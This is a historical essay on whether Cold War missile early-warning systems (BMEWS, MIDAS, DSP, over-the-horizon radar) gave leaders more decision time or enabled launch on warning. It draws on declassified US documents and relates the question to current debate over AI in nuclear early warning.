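# Whether better Cold War missile warning bought decision time or enabled launch on warning

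## What is being tested, and what do launch on warning and riding out an attack mean?

Missile early warning systems use radars and satellites to detect a ballistic missile attack before the warheads arrive. The United States built its first large system, a radar chain called the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), in the early 1960s. In the early 1970s it added the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP). The Soviet Union also built radars and satellites. BMEWS gave American commanders about fifteen minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. Contractors who studied the satellites in 1971 said they gave nearly thirty.

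Over roughly the same years, the United States acquired the ability to fire its land-based missiles before an incoming attack could hit them, and by 1979 its war plan contained an option to do so. One reading of this history, called absorption, is that staff procedures used up the extra minutes of warning, or commanders used them to launch sooner, so the president had no more time to think than before. The rival reading is that a leader who learns of an attack earlier has more time to find out whether it is real and decide how to respond.

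Machine learning has revived both readings. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises the possibility that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a public debate in Washington over whether algorithms that sift incoming intelligence faster might give an American president more time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* presents both sides: quicker recognition of a launch "could buy back time", but fear of faster warfare could also push states towards launching on warning. The evidence from AI systems is still too thin to choose between the two. The Cold War record concerns different machines, but it has the advantage that the sensors did get faster and some of the war planning is now public.

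### Flight times and kinds of warning

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket that can reach another continent. The Minuteman, the most important American ICBM in this history, stood ready in hardened underground silos. McDonnell Douglas' *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, estimated that an ICBM would take thirty minutes or more to fly from the central Soviet Union to those silos. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) starts much closer. The study estimated that an SLBM could arrive over the silos in ten to twelve minutes on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and quicker than the usual arc, but it treated this as a capability the Soviet Union might develop later.

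Soviet SLBMs of the period were not accurate enough to destroy hardened silos, but they could hit bomber bases and command centres. In theory they could also "pin down" the Minuteman force. Warheads exploding high above the missile fields would emit X-rays that could wreck any missile launched, and the bursts would continue until Soviet ICBMs arrived to destroy the silos. An attack therefore has several arrival times, and the earliest may matter more than when the ICBMs reach the silos.

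Tactical warning is evidence from radars and satellites that an attack has begun. Strategic warning is intelligence, before any launch, that someone is preparing one. Official usage can be looser. The Nautilus Institute notes that US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, defines strategic warning as notice that may come from minutes to days or longer before hostilities start. The dispute here is entirely about minutes of tactical warning. Attack assessment follows tactical warning and involves judging whether the warning is real, how large the attack is and where it is heading.

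### The launch postures

A launch posture determines when a country launches its missiles relative to the enemy's launch. Pre-emption means launching first, on strategic warning alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) defines launch on warning as launching when the attacked country's sensors indicate an attack and before any enemy weapon has detonated. Riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating with the forces that survive.

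The term "launch under attack" can mislead readers because it has had several meanings. When the US Joint Chiefs of Staff added it to their dictionary around 1979, they defined it as launch after tactical warning and "prior to first impact", which makes it a milder name for launch on warning. Others have used it to mean launching when bombs are already falling, as the phrase suggests. The National Security Archive, for example, applies it to a 1958 State Department scenario in which bombs and missiles were falling on British and American territory. Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and ICBMs, used the term somewhat differently. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became the best-known analyst of the subject, commanders with advance authority to act had to wait for confirmation of an attack, and the command reserved "launch under attack" for that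 delayed response.

English writers often translate the Soviet term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as "launch on warning", but it meant launching while the attack is still arriving, and only after the first nuclear explosions on home territory are certain. "Launch from under attack" is a better translation. An American document and a translated Soviet one can therefore use nearly identical words when one means a launch ordered before the first explosion and the other means a launch ordered after it. Not every Russian author keeps to this vocabulary. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general, sorts Cold War nuclear strikes into first strike, launch-on-warning strike and retaliatory strike, and writes that the decision to launch on warning can be made before any missile lands. Whether the Soviet Union ever adopted that posture is disputed.

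The difference counts most when the alarm is false, because a false alarm produces no explosions.

| Posture | When the missiles leave | What could set it off by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Before the enemy launches | Misread intelligence |
| Launch on warning; launch under attack (Joint Chiefs) | After detection, before the first explosion | False or misread sensor data |
| Launch from under attack (Soviet) | After the first confirmed explosions, while the attack continues | A false warning together with a mistaken report of explosions |
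| Ride-out | After the attack | Very little, since the damage is there to see |

### The time identity

For a leader who wants missiles gone before the enemy's arrive, the time left to decide follows from subtraction:

**decision window = flight time − detection delay − assessment and conferencing − transmission − launch and escape**

Detection delay runs from the enemy's launch to the first sensor report. Assessment and conferencing cover checking that report and gathering the people who must advise or decide. Transmission covers formatting and sending the order. The last term includes the time crews take to decode and verify the order and the time the missile takes to climb to safety, since a rocket is fragile while its engines burn. McDonnell Douglas estimated that a Minuteman needed about 150 seconds of flight before explosions near its base could no longer do it much harm.

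Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive, and that assessment takes five minutes, transmission three, and launch and escape five. The leader then has two minutes to decide if radar first detects the attack at minute fifteen, but fifteen minutes if a satellite detects it at minute two. The leader gains all thirteen minutes from the earlier detection, provided nobody changes anything else. The dispute over absorption is about whether that condition holds.

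The subtraction is a simplification, because assessment and decision can overlap. In the timeline of the American procedure that the disarmament group Global Zero (2020) drew up, ground radars are still confirming the attack between minutes ten and fifteen, while the president is already taking briefings and deliberating. The flight time used should be that of the first warhead able to stop the launch. McDonnell Douglas counted launch on warning as defeated if one submarine-launched warhead could explode over a missile field before the first Minuteman had climbed out of its reach. If the flight time in the satellite example is twelve minutes instead of thirty, the window is minus three minutes, and launch on warning is impossible however fast the leader decides.

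This arithmetic does not constrain a leader who is prepared to ride out the attack. Dvorkin writes that retaliatory strikes leave time to analyse the situation and catch errors in the data. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that launch on warning may compress the decision to minutes, where other scenarios allow days or weeks. Similarly, *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes that the United States adopt a "decide-under-attack" posture to remove the time limit on the president's decision.

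Riding out an attack requires that enough weapons survive, along with someone authorized to order their use and a working communications link between the two. In *MX Missile Basing* (1981), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined the basing options for one new ICBM. A force on small submarines would be highly survivable. A force on aircraft would survive if the planes took off immediately on warning, but if the Soviet Union then destroyed the airfields where they could refuel, the president would have to use the missiles within five or six hours or lose them. Launch on warning would allow far less time.

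The aircraft case also shows that warning is useful even to a government that never intends to launch missiles on it, because bombers can take off and leaders can move to safer command posts. In this history, "launch on warning" refers only to missiles because they, unlike bombers, cannot return once launched.

### Three routes of absorption

The simplest way to lose the time gained from earlier detection is through procedure. Officials use the extra minutes for more checks, a larger conference or a slower and safer launch drill. Some of these uses are worthwhile. If staff use four of the new minutes to wait for a radar to confirm a satellite report, those minutes don't give the leader more time to decide, but they reduce the chance of acting on a false alarm. A fair test has to separate minutes used to check the warning from minutes used to format messages, because only the checking served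 part of the purpose of deliberation.

Absorption through **posture** works differently, and here the time identity can mislead. Without any warning, a leader cannot launch before impact, so the window is zero or less and the leader can retaliate only after riding out the attack. If good sensors then open a window of, say, fifteen minutes, the leader has gained fifteen minutes according to the identity. But a few years earlier the same leader would have waited, looked at the damage and then decided, so the time for the decision has shrunk from hours to minutes. Both measurements are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the leader treats the new deadline as real or regards early launch as an extra option that can safely be passed up.

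The **adversary** can also take the time back by shortening the missile's flight. McDonnell Douglas expected satellites to cover the Soviet submarines' launch areas by 1973 and thought this would save considerable time, but said a depressed-trajectory missile could cancel the improvement. Under the procedures of 1971, the Minuteman force could be ready to launch about nineteen minutes after an attack began. Better warning and changes in doctrine might cut that to eleven minutes or less, while the submarine missile needed ten to twelve. The depressed-trajectory missile was only a forecast. The history of the 1960s and 1970s is mainly a test of whether procedure and posture absorbed the time, and provides much less evidence of how an opponent reacts.

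### Capability, planned option and reliance

People who argue about whether the United States "had" launch on warning often confuse three conditions. A country has the *capability* if its sensors, communications and missiles are fast enough. It has a *planned option* if the war plan contains such a launch, with targets assigned and orders drafted. It *relies* on launch on warning if its forces or its deterrent threat would fail without it.

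American officials themselves distinguished between being able to launch on warning and having a policy of doing so. In 1970 Harold Brown, a delegate to the arms talks with Moscow and later secretary of defense, favoured a capability to launch on "unambiguous" warning but did not necessarily want a doctrine of doing so. President Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear weapons employment, PD-59, did not make launch on warning American policy, but it called for pre-planned options that would make it possible. The Reagan administration's successor directive, NSDD-13, stated that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what it would do. The Office of Technology Assessment examined full reliance on launch on warning, with MX missiles in vulnerable silos that could escape destruction only by being launched before the attacking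 warheads arrived. It judged this technically feasible, but it would require a momentous decision within a few minutes, based on data from remote sensors.

These conditions put different amounts of pressure on a president. A president who merely has the capability to launch on warning can ignore it. Once the option is in the plan, officers will present it during the few minutes in which it can be used. If the country relies on launching on warning, declining to do so means losing weapons it has counted on. In a 1978 study since published by the National Security Archive, Defense Department analysts accepted that a president might manage to choose retaliation within minutes, but they objected to any policy that would force him to. Changing the forces can remove the pressure altogether. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* observes that a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles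 has none that it would need to launch on warning.

### What would count as evidence

If procedure absorbs the added warning time, timetables should show the leader's share staying roughly flat as detection improves, while the time taken by other steps grows. A larger share for the leader would favour the rival view, as would a false alarm in which the extra minutes or the extra sensor let someone find the mistake.

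Absorption through posture is harder to establish because the order of events proves little. The satellites arrived in the same years that American officials began to fear Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy Minuteman in its silos. If that fear drove the change, better warning made the new posture possible but did not cause it, and planners with safe missiles would not have adopted it. Documents in which officials cite the new sensors as the reason to launch early would support absorption, while documents in which they start from vulnerable silos and seek a remedy would count against it, or at least suggest it played a smaller part.

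*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the danger from AI will depend on how confident a state is in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after being attacked. Applied to the Cold War, this implies that a state sure its forces would survive could keep the extra warning time for making a decision, while a state afraid of losing them would use it to launch sooner. Other countries provide a test, since one with good warning, vulnerable missiles and no launch-on-warning option would be hard to reconcile with either this explanation or absorption.

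Officials' public statements should be given less weight because officials had a reason to be vague. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials preferred to keep Moscow guessing about whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy. No leader has ever had to decide whether to launch under a real missile attack, so the evidence consists of plans, exercises, technical studies and false alarms. There is less of it for the Soviet Union, whose nuclear strategy is "largely undocumented", according to the National Security Archive. The American record also has gaps, and the date at which planners believed they had a working capability remains classified.

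## What could the new radars and satellites see, and how early?

In the 1950s, when the Soviet threat came from bombers, American commanders could expect hours of warning. Between 1955 and 1957, the United States built the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of radars across the top of North America. Its main radars could detect an aircraft up to 160 nautical miles away. McNamara (1961), then secretary of defense, wrote to Senator John Stennis that American bases would probably have at least two to four hours' warning before bombers arrived.

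The line also produced a great many false alarms. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history for the Defense Department, describes a test in the summer of 1958 in which American military aircraft flew through the line 73 times. The search radars detected every flight, but their automatic alarm went off about 9,750 times, and only 14 percent of those alarms were genuine. A second type of radar, which covered low altitudes, gave as many as four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it. Likely causes included clouds, ice floes and electronic interference. When a bomber was hours away, there was time to send a fighter to check a suspicious echo, but a fighter cannot check a suspected missile.

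### BMEWS and the horizon

An ICBM would cross the Arctic far above the DEW Line's reach and land about thirty minutes after launch. The United States built BMEWS to detect such missiles. Its first station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating in September 1960, followed by Clear in Alaska in June 1961 and Fylingdales in England in January 1964. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the radars had a range of about 3,000 miles and gave a minimum of close to fifteen minutes' warning. They also supplied a rough count of the warheads and an approximate time and area of impact. These reports went to the joint U.S.-Canadian North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) and immediately on to displays at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command.

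The fifteen minutes follow largely from geometry. The radars' waves travel in nearly straight lines, and the Earth curves away beneath them. If a target is at height *h*, a radar on the ground has a clear line of sight to it only within a distance, measured over the ground, of

**d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))**

where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 3,960 miles, and the angle is in radians. A missile 60 miles up is therefore visible from about 700 miles away, one 200 miles up from about 1,200 miles, and one 600 miles up from about 2,050 miles. Thule is well over 2,000 miles from the nearest Soviet missile fields of the period. When a missile's engines burn out, it is perhaps 200 miles up and a few hundred miles along its course, so it is still below Thule's horizon. It comes into view only later, as it coasts towards the top of its arc. By the time the radar has tracked it well enough to raise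 an alarm, half the flight may be over.

McNamara estimated 15 to 25 minutes of warning for the kind of attack he considered most probable through 1963, but cautioned that this could fall as Soviet rockets improved. Much of the variation comes from the missile's path. A missile on a high arc rises above the horizon sooner and takes longer to come down than one on a flat path. Even with the English station finished, BMEWS would cover only missiles that came down at between 15 and 60 degrees to the horizontal. Missiles on flatter or steeper paths could get past it, as could any missile from the south.

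BMEWS also could not detect missiles launched from submarines. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis the United States had no system that could detect a launch from Cuba, as Wainstein and colleagues point out, so even bombers on alert in the south-east were extremely vulnerable. An enemy could also jam the radars, feed them false signals or bomb them, since hardening them was impractical. McNamara was not very worried about this, because interference on the scale needed to hide a mass attack would itself be a warning.

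The most immediate use of the fifteen minutes was to save the bombers. In the early 1960s Strategic Air Command kept half its B-52s on an alert matched to the BMEWS warning time, and it could launch the whole alert force in as little as eleven minutes. Missile crews could use the warning to advance their countdowns, but Wainstein and colleagues note that they could not launch before a decision to attack, as the bombers could. The Joint Chiefs also argued repeatedly that warning gave the country's leaders more opportunity to work out a response, and this argument gained weight over the decade.

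### Waiting for the explosion

BMEWS could report incoming objects but could not confirm a nuclear explosion. The Bomb Alarm System, which the United States was installing in 1960, detected only nuclear explosions. Its detectors stood near likely targets and responded to the flash, so it could give no warning before the first detonation.

Some officials wanted a bomb alarm system because its signals would be hard to mistake. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes a July 1960 paper by the National Security Council's planning board. The board doubted that BMEWS or its successors could provide warning that was both early and highly reliable, so it stressed the need for a "reliable bomb alarm system" to confirm actual hits. Later sensors were largely attempts to provide earlier warning without losing that certainty, but the next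 one developed gave unreliable warning.

### Over-the-horizon radar

High-frequency radio can get round the curve of the Earth because the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, reflects it back down. Project 440-L, the American warning system built on this principle, had transmitters on one side of the Soviet Union and China and receivers on the other, as Burr explains. The signal bounced between the ionosphere and the ground all the way across, and a missile climbing through its path disturbed it. The Naval Research Laboratory had a prototype over-the-horizon radar, MADRE, running on Chesapeake Bay by August 1961, but 440-L did not enter service until the late 1960s.

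In principle, 440-L could detect a mass launch within minutes, long before BMEWS could. But it relied on disturbances in a radio signal, which could have other causes and did not show where the missiles were going.

The best official figures on reliability come from *Talking Paper on Firing on Warning Issue* (Lynn 1969), which Lynn, a National Security Council staff member, prepared for Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser. Half of the initial over-the-horizon radar reports were false, and after ten more minutes of processing 10 percent were still false. BMEWS produced 40 to 50 false reports a year. The new infrared satellite might produce one a year.

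No one had ever fired missiles at the United States, so the "true" reports must have been of other launches, presumably tests. The percentages therefore don't measure how likely a report of an *attack* was to be right. Lynn was also writing talking points against firing missiles on warning, which gave him a reason to dwell on false alarms. The satellite figure weakens his argument, since it makes launch on warning look more workable, but it was a forecast, as the first satellite of that type was still eighteen months from launch.

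Even so, checking an over-the-horizon radar's report would have used up nearly all of its lead over BMEWS. If the radar reported a launch at minute three, ten minutes of processing would last until minute thirteen, when BMEWS would be about to make its own report. Even after processing, one report in ten would be wrong.

### MIDAS: a good idea that kept failing

A satellite can detect a rocket's hot exhaust in infrared light, and if it is looking down on the launch site, it does not have to wait for the missile to rise above the horizon. American government scientists were measuring the radiation from rocket flames by 1948, and Richelson's *Space-Based Early Warning* (2013) traces the satellite programme from that work. In 1955 William Kellogg and Sidney Passman of RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, suggested that detection from orbit might be feasible. By November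 1958 the Air Force had a project called the Missile Defense Alarm System, or MIDAS.

It was not clear that the idea would work in practice, because a sensor has to pick out the rocket against sunlight reflected from clouds, which is also bright in infrared. In March 1959 a panel of the president's science advisers decided that building the system was not yet justified. A review group under Jack Ruina, head of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, was more pessimistic in a report it drafted on 1 November 1961. The group thought it impossible to predict whether a useful version could be ready within ten years. Two days later McNamara sent Stennis his letter, which still gave July 1964 as the planned date for MIDAS to be working.

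Failures in the test flights strengthened the sceptics' case. MIDAS 1, launched in February 1960, never separated from its booster and fell into the Atlantic. MIDAS 2 reached orbit that May and briefly sent back infrared data before its communications link failed. In August 1962 McNamara ordered the Air Force to drop its deployment plans, over the objections of General Bernard Schriever, who ran the service's weapons development. That December the booster carrying MIDAS 6 broke up and exploded shortly after launch.

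MIDAS 7 changed the debate over whether satellites could detect missile launches. It went into orbit on 9 May 1963 and operated for 47 days, during which the Air Force and Navy scheduled Minuteman and Polaris launches as targets for it. It detected every one of those launched in the first half of that period. MIDAS 8 failed to reach orbit, but MIDAS 9 again detected launches. These flights were good evidence that detection from orbit worked, though only for launches the testers had arranged. They did not show that a satellite could last long enough to keep a regular watch or could detect fainter rockets.

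A second series of flights in 1966 addressed those questions. The goal was to develop satellites that could work for up to six months, detect submarine-launched and medium-range missiles, and locate a launch point to within eight to ten miles. The June flight failed because of its booster, but the August and October flights succeeded. At least one of them detected the SS-N-6, a Soviet submarine missile with a very dim exhaust. The Pentagon then decided to build an operational system.

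### The Defense Support Program

The MIDAS satellites flew about 2,000 miles up and moved constantly over the ground, so continuous watch required a fleet. The plan McNamara described in 1961 had eight, and earlier plans had twelve or twenty. DSP used a much higher orbit, 22,300 miles above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. From there each sensor could watch about a third of the globe, and three satellites made up the first full constellation. The first DSP satellite, launched on 5 November 1970, missed its intended orbit, but the second reached its station and began to monitor Soviet and Chinese launches.

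The instrument was an infrared telescope, set at an angle to the satellite's axis. According to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 3)*, the whole satellite spun six times a minute, so the telescope swept the face of the Earth every ten seconds. Unlike a forest fire, a missile moves between sweeps, and ground computers could use that movement to work out where it had come from. The first models had 2,000 detectors and separate sensors for nuclear explosions.

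DSP could detect a missile launched inside a satellite's field of view only after the missile had climbed above the clouds and appeared on several sweeps. It typically detected a Soviet launch within about ninety seconds of lift-off. That left about twenty-eight minutes of a thirty-minute flight, which explains the figure of nearly thirty minutes.

The usual comparison, fifteen minutes from radar and nearly thirty from satellites, may overstate what the satellites added, because it compares the radars' minimum warning with the satellites' warning of an ordinary missile flight. McNamara expected the MIDAS satellites to give warning only three to five minutes before the BMEWS radars in the raid he considered most probable through 1964. This is consistent with his estimate that BMEWS alone might give up to 25 minutes' warning of such a raid. The satellites added far more warning, fifteen minutes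 or more in the worst case, of missiles on flat trajectories or from the south, which the radars might see very late or miss altogether.

DSP also had weaknesses. It could see a missile only while the engines burned. The warheads then coasted, too cool for the sensor to follow, and the satellite could estimate only roughly where they would land. The satellite over Eurasia sent its data to a single large ground station at Nurrungar in the Australian outback.

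Fires could still produce strong, real signals that left analysts unsure what they were looking at. Richelson (2007), in *Space-Based Early Warning*, an earlier edition of his history, includes a memorandum about five occasions in October and November 1975 when a DSP satellite picked up intense infrared light, once for more than four hours. Some officials feared that the Soviet Union was testing a laser to blind the satellite, but they eventually concluded that the most likely source was burning pipelines. Nobody mistook these events for a missile attack.

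### Sizing the attack and watching the sea

Neither system was good enough for attack assessment. The satellite gave a poor indication of where the warheads were heading, and BMEWS gave only a rough idea of the attack's size and targets.

The United States hoped to do better with the Perimeter Acquisition Radar, designed for the Safeguard missile defence system. This phased-array radar steered its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, so it could follow many objects at once. In January 1971 Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst whose memorandum appears in Burr, expected such radars to provide "absolute certainty" about the size of an attack, its origin and its targets. They were not yet in service when he wrote, and no real attack ever tested his prediction. Like BMEWS, the radar could not see below the horizon, so although it could describe an attack better, it could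 do so only once the warheads were well on their way.

Submarine-launched missiles posed a harder problem. McNamara told Stennis in 1961 that the United States could not detect a submarine-launched missile and might not be able to until about 1965. The gap lasted into the early 1970s, when DSP and radars on the American coasts began to cover the waters from which such missiles could be launched. In 1980 the Air Force began introducing phased-array radars called PAVE PAWS for the same purpose. Earlier detection helped less than it did against ICBMs because submarine-launched missiles had much shorter flights.

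The Soviet Union was also testing a weapon that could bypass the northern radars. A fractional orbital bombardment system would send a warhead part way round the Earth in a low orbit, so it could arrive from almost any direction, including over the South Pole. According to The Space Review, radar might not detect such a weapon until five minutes before impact, and satellites offered the best chance of seeing it launched.

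### Why two kinds of sensor?

Infrared satellites detect a missile's burning engine in the first few minutes of flight, and radar detects the coasting missile or warhead later. Their false alarms also have different causes. The Moon returns a radar echo, and Lynn mentioned geese and sunspots as possible causes of false alarms, but none of these looks like a rocket engine to an infrared telescope. A pipeline fire may dazzle the telescope, but it produces nothing for a radar in Greenland to track. These differences are the reason for dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles should confirm an attack.

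Lynn's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the rule helps. Take 45 false reports a year from BMEWS and one from the satellite, and suppose that a radar report counts as confirmation if it comes within half an hour of the satellite's. If the errors are independent, the expected number of false confirmations is

**45 × 1 × (30 minutes / 525,600 minutes in a year) ≈ 0.0026 a year**

or about one in four centuries. Either sensor alone would have given at least one false alarm a year.

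The assumption that the two sensors' false alarms are independent is reasonable for geese and pipeline fires, but much less so for faults in the computers and communications lines that carry both sensors' reports. Such faults can create a warning that neither sensor sent. In November 1979, Minuteman crews received warning of a massive Soviet strike that did not exist (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). That alarm and those of 1980 arose in the warning system's computers. A second sensor can't prevent these faults, but it gives staff another source to check.

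Officials had wanted this cross-check from early on. McNamara told Stennis that MIDAS would improve the "reliability and certainty of warning" as well as lengthen it, and elsewhere in the letter he described its purpose simply as adding confidence. This supports the view that better warning was meant to improve decisions, since a commander who only wanted to launch sooner would have less reason to pay for a cross-check.

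The cross-check takes time, however. If the satellite detects an ICBM attack at minute two and BMEWS detects it at minute fifteen, a president who waits for both gets a confirmed warning no earlier than BMEWS alone would have given one in 1961. The satellite adds thirteen minutes of unconfirmed warning. To use them to decide whether to launch missiles, the president would have to start deciding before the radars had detected anything.

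## How did launch on warning enter American war plans?

American officials were discussing launch on warning before they had any sensor that could detect a missile attack. In 1958 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked Washington for an agreed procedure for deciding on nuclear retaliation. In a memo, Robert Fearey, a State Department official, considered when the two governments might use one. One case was a Soviet attack that electronic sensors had detected but that had not yet landed. Fearey thought "there might be time" to discuss whether the warning was accurate and whether to launch in response. Burr takes the memo as a sign that even civilians assumed such a launch would be possible and necessary.

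On 3 June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on the president's Science Advisory Committee, told President Eisenhower that he doubted the value of trying to shoot missiles down. He saw more promise in infrared sensors that could detect Soviet missiles as they took off, because the warning would give time to "ready our missiles so that they can be fired before they are destroyed". Wiesner thus already intended the extra minutes to be used for launching. He was not promoting the MIDAS satellite, which the science advisers doubted would work. They preferred to put infrared detectors on high-flying U-2 aircraft.

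### The objection to "irrecallable" missiles

The first recorded objections came a year later. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, wanted a missile force in Europe that could react two to five minutes after warning and could also survive an attack. In June 1960 Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, asked why a force that could survive an attack needed "instant reaction."

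The National Security Council's planning board raised a different problem in July. Bombers could take off on a doubtful warning because commanders could call them back. Under Positive Control, a procedure Eisenhower had approved in 1958, they would fly to holding points in the Arctic and wait for an order to attack or return. But the board thought it "questionable" that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's report alone. It called avoiding a launch on a false warning "essential". As Burr reads the paper, the board tacitly favoured waiting until nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack.

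Eisenhower approved the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American nuclear war plan, that autumn. It contained options for pre-emption and retaliation, but no released document shows an option for launch on warning. The first BMEWS radar had just begun operating.

### McNamara's two answers

In 1961 Senator Stennis asked McNamara whether fifteen minutes' warning would be enough to pass on the warning, give the order and launch before enemy weapons landed. McNamara answered that it would. In that time, he wrote, the government could assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president and send out the order. Strategic Air Command could then launch all its alert bombers, all its Atlas E missiles and a third of its Atlas Ds.

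Burr observes that this amounts to a launch-on-warning capability but doubts it would have worked. The Atlas was a cumbersome liquid-fuelled rocket, and crews could not fire it quickly unless it was already fuelled and on alert. McNamara was also answering a question about what was feasible, and he did not tell Stennis that the United States planned to launch its missiles this way.

The Minuteman missile made a fast launch more believable because it burned solid fuel, so crews didn't have to pump in propellant before firing. In October 1962 Eugene Zuckert, secretary of the Air Force, told President Kennedy that once the first twenty missiles were on normal alert, all twenty could launch in thirty seconds.

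McNamara's other answer is better known but less well documented. General Schriever, who was trying to save MIDAS, reportedly told him that the satellites would make launch on warning possible. According to a witness, McNamara was "furious". He is supposed to have replied that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary and Kennedy was president, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs".

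The account of this exchange comes from an interview that Jack Ruina gave long afterwards to Richelson, the historian of the satellites. Ruina had led the Pentagon group that was so pessimistic about MIDAS, so he was not neutral about Schriever's sales pitch. The meeting has no firm date, although it fits the 1962 quarrel over MIDAS. Burr has found no document in which Schriever argues for launch on warning.

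Still, the story is consistent with what McNamara did. According to the National Security Archive, he refused to deploy MIDAS in August 1962 because it cost too much, it duplicated other systems, and hardened silos had made early warning less important. The last reason makes sense only if the missiles are meant to survive an attack and then retaliate. The figure of 10,000 reflects the same preference, since a force that large could lose most of its missiles and still retaliate. If Ruina remembered correctly, the general responsible for MIDAS wanted to use its warning time to launch sooner, and McNamara rejected both launch on warning and MIDAS itself.

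Apart from saving its own missiles, the Air Force had another motive for launching early, which was to hit Soviet bombers and missiles before they left their bases. In August 1964 Zuckert described Minuteman's chief targets as about 600 "time-urgent" Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and similar installations. These were worth hitting only while the weapons were still there. Burr infers that the Air Force must have been thinking in terms of pre-emption or launch on warning. His inference is reasonable, because a force that rode out a Soviet attack would be firing at many empty bases.

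### The pindown attack

Strategic Air Command took up launch on warning in 1968 because of the **pindown attack**, in which nuclear explosions from submarine-launched missiles would keep Minuteman missiles in their silos until Soviet ICBMs arrived. Such an attack would be hard to carry out. If the first submarine warhead arrived after twelve minutes and the ICBMs after thirty, the submarines would have to keep up the explosions for eighteen minutes over every targeted missile field. McDonnell Douglas analysts concluded in 1971 that the Soviet Union was several years away from being able to do this. They also thought the United States could make the tactic impractical by building more radiation-resistant missiles.

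According to excerpts from Strategic Air Command's official history for 1968, its planners judged that "a fire on warning doctrine was the best military answer to the pindown threat", but they also considered it "politically unacceptable". The National Security Archive speculates that this was because it would have reduced the president's control over the decision to launch.

The planners did not expect the political obstacle to last. They thought new warning systems and "streamlined national command authority procedures" might make firing on warning more acceptable. The missiles would also need a "minimum reaction posture", with different safety rules and shorter crew checklists.

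This document gives the strongest support of any released so far to the idea that the new warning time went towards enabling launch on warning rather than giving leaders longer to decide. Two years before the first DSP satellite launch, the officers who would fire the missiles were counting on better sensors to win approval for a doctrine they already favoured. Their wish to fire early came from fear of losing the missiles, not from the sensors.

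Launching on warning was also an awkward response to this threat, because the president would have to decide before the first submarine-launched warhead arrived, which would leave less time than an attack by ICBMs alone.

### The White House says no

In 1969 launch on warning became a public embarrassment for the Nixon administration, which wanted to build anti-ballistic missiles to protect the Minuteman silos. Opponents, apparently including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested that the country could protect its missiles by launching them on warning. Lynn wrote his paper on false alarms that May to help Kissinger answer this argument when he met newspaper columnists. The White House maintained that firing on warning was "dangerous and irresponsible".

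Lynn did worry about false alarms, but the administration also needed to discredit launch on warning as an alternative to a weapon it wanted. It did not promise never to adopt launch on warning. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, expressed the "hope" that no administration or Congress ever would. American arms negotiators quoted this to their Soviet counterparts in May 1970, after the subject came up in the talks.

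### What changed when the satellites were in sight

By the following winter, officials were discussing launch on warning more practically. In October 1970, Paul Nitze, a member of the arms-talks delegation, had listed it as one of three answers to vulnerable silos, but called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. On 21 January 1971, at a meeting of the government's General Advisory Committee on arms control, Harold Brown said that a Soviet ICBM attack would risk an American launch on warning. Commander James Martin added that the president would have "about 20 minutes" in which he might decide on one.

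Eight days later the State Department's intelligence bureau answered a question from Leon Sloss about launch on warning. Sloss was an official in another bureau who would later run the Carter administration's targeting review. Frank Perez wrote the main paper. He expected the over-the-horizon radar, the DSP satellite and the new phased-array radars to together provide "unambiguous warning". He thought Soviet planners would realise that the United States could get the Minutemen "off the ground in time", and that this would discourage them from attacking.

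Perez also thought early warning would give the president more choice. The president could respond to "his assessment of the situation" instead of riding out an attack and responding with whatever weapons survived. Perez proposed firing only 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles, at valuable military targets away from cities, so that Moscow would have a reason to spare American cities. He added that he was "not advocating" the adoption of launch on warning.

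Perez's paper makes better warning seem to help both decision-making and a fast launch. But the president would have only minutes to choose the option Perez proposed, and the limited reply depended on sensors showing, before the warheads landed, that the Soviet attack was itself limited to military targets. The National Security Archive considers Perez too optimistic about how quickly sensors could show this, and doubts that a strike by 250 missiles would have limited the war.

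Brown made his own case for a capability to launch on warning in a letter to Kissinger on 3 May 1971. He argued that the Soviet Union could threaten the Minuteman silos if it put several accurate warheads on each of its largest missiles, but that an American capability to launch on unambiguous warning would still make the attack "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He admitted that it was not a "sure tactic" because a warning could be false. He thought the United States could acquire the capability fairly easily by the mid-1970s. He had Soviet bomber bases in mind as targets.

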